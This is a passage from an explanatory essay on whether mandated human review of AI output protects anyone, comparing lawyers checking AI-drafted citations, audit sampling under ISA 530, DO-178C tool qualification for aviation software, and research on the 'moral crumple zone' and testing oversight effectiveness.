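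Suppose a brief has 50 citations, and a lawyer needs four minutes to find and read each source. Checking all 50 would take about 3.3 hours. Software that showed each quotation beside the original passage might cut the time to one minute per citation, or 50 minutes in total. But even if the software never made a mistake, a lawyer would still have to make all 50 checks.

Some judges apply this requirement to the whole text. The *Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* (2025), issued by one judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, requires everyone who helped draft a filing to certify that a person reviewed any AI-written language for accuracy, even if it was later edited. A nationwide approach seems unlikely soon. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that the federal judiciary is close to shelving its work on AI rules, partly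 because of the burden on lawyers and disagreement over how to define AI.

### Sampling in financial audits

Auditors sign opinions on company accounts without checking every transaction. International Standard on Auditing 530 lets them test a sample and draw conclusions about the rest if they meet certain conditions.

Suppose an auditor is testing the £100 million that the insurance company paid in claims last year. The auditor first decides what the test is for and confirms that the list of payments suits that purpose and is complete, because nobody can select a payment that isn't on the list. The auditor then sets the largest total error they would tolerate, say £1 million. The sample must be large enough to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, and every payment must have a chance of being selected. Auditors usually check every payment large enough for a single mistake to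 exceed the limit.

If the auditor samples £2 million of payments and finds £10,000 of overpayments, the error rate is 0.5%. At that rate, the whole £100 million would contain £500,000 of overpayments. This is below the limit, but the auditor must still consider whether the sample might be misleading and investigate what caused each error. A misread policy clause, for example, could affect many other payments.

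The auditor's opinion gives "reasonable assurance", meaning high but not absolute confidence, that the accounts as a whole are free of material errors. This suits investors, who care about the total, better than a customer who was underpaid by £3,000. The standard also covers only the audit of accounts, so the company can't use it to justify sending letters that nobody has read.

### Qualified tools in aviation

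DO-178C, the main standard for software on aircraft, normally requires engineers to check the results of each stage of development, for example by comparing the code with the design. They can drop or reduce a check if a "qualified" tool does the work. To qualify a tool, they must show aviation regulators that it provides at least as much confidence as the process it replaces.

The evidence required depends on what the tool could get wrong and how dangerous a failure of the aircraft's software would be. There are five levels, of which level 1 is the strictest:

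| What the tool does | Software whose failure could be catastrophic | Software whose failure would have minor effects |
|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the aircraft's software | Level 1 | Level 4 |
| Automates one check, and its results justify dropping another | Level 4 | Level 5 |
| Only automates a check | Level 5 | Level 5 |

A tool that writes code needs the most evidence because it can put an error into the aircraft, whereas a checking tool can only fail to find one. At level 5, the developers must define what the tool should do and show that it does so in the setting where they will use it. At level 1, they must also show that the tool was built about as rigorously as the most critical aircraft software, with detailed requirements, design reviews and tests.

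Qualification covers a particular use on a particular project. The developers tell the regulator in advance which checks the tool will replace. If they change the tool or use it differently, they have to consider whether the evidence still applies.

A language model would struggle to qualify as a tool that writes code, because nobody can trace its behaviour to detailed requirements and its output may vary for the same input. Under DO-178B, the previous version of the standard, only tools that always gave the same output for the same input in the same environment could qualify. But a tool needs to qualify only if engineers want to skip checking its output, so they could in principle let an AI write the code and use a qualified tool for some of the checks, much as a proof checker can accept a proof without anyone trusting the proof's author.

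The EU may add oversight requirements for AI used as a safety component in aviation. The amending law published by the Council of the EU requires future aviation rules on such systems to take into account the AI Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 14 on human oversight.

### Does a required reviewer protect anyone?

A rule can require human review without ensuring that reviewers have enough time for it. If the insurance company's AI wrote a million letters a year and the same specialists had to approve them all, they would have 30 seconds for each. They would have to approve letters they had barely read, and the company could then blame them for the mistakes.

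Elish (2019) calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples to protect the passengers, and a human operator can similarly absorb the blame when an automated system they barely controlled fails. For example, after an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment, although it is difficult to keep watching a machine that rarely needs help.

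*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews 41 such policies and argues that people mostly can't perform the required oversight, and that requiring it makes flawed systems look safe. Green would make agencies show that the proposed oversight works before they adopt a system.

Courts have sometimes recognised that the person who signs may have had little control. In a Delaware case described in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with invented authorities, but fined only two of them. The third had received the brief at the last minute but accepted responsibility.

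The argument for requiring a responsible person is that people harmed by a mistake need someone to hold to account. An AI system can't pay compensation or lose a licence. In New York, a judge ordered a lawyer who had filed false AI citations to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Without a responsible lawyer, they might have had to bear the cost of the extra work themselves.

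The threat of punishment can also make people more careful, though small fines may not be enough. Suppose checking a brief costs a lawyer $1,200 in time, and one unchecked brief in 50 leads to a $3,000 fine. Skipping the check then costs an average of $60 per brief in fines. The risk of losing a case, a client or a licence is probably a stronger incentive. Henderson reports that court cases involving invented citations fell worldwide in 2026, but Damien Charlotin, the researcher who tracks them, attributes the drop to greater awareness and better models. Publicity about punishments may have added to that awareness.

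Accountability is a reason to make somebody responsible, but it doesn't require that person to recheck everything. An auditor, for example, takes responsibility for an opinion based on samples. Accountability also works better when it falls on whoever can change the process. A claims specialist can read more carefully, but only the company can hire more specialists, slow down the AI or buy better checking software. The AI Act partly reflects this, since its oversight duties fall mainly on the organisations that supply and use AI systems rather than on the employees who monitor them.

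A regulator would still need to find out whether the oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure how effective the oversight is. A checklist could confirm that the insurance company's specialists had completed their training and signed every letter, but only a test with planted errors would show whether they catch 60% of the mistakes or 10%.
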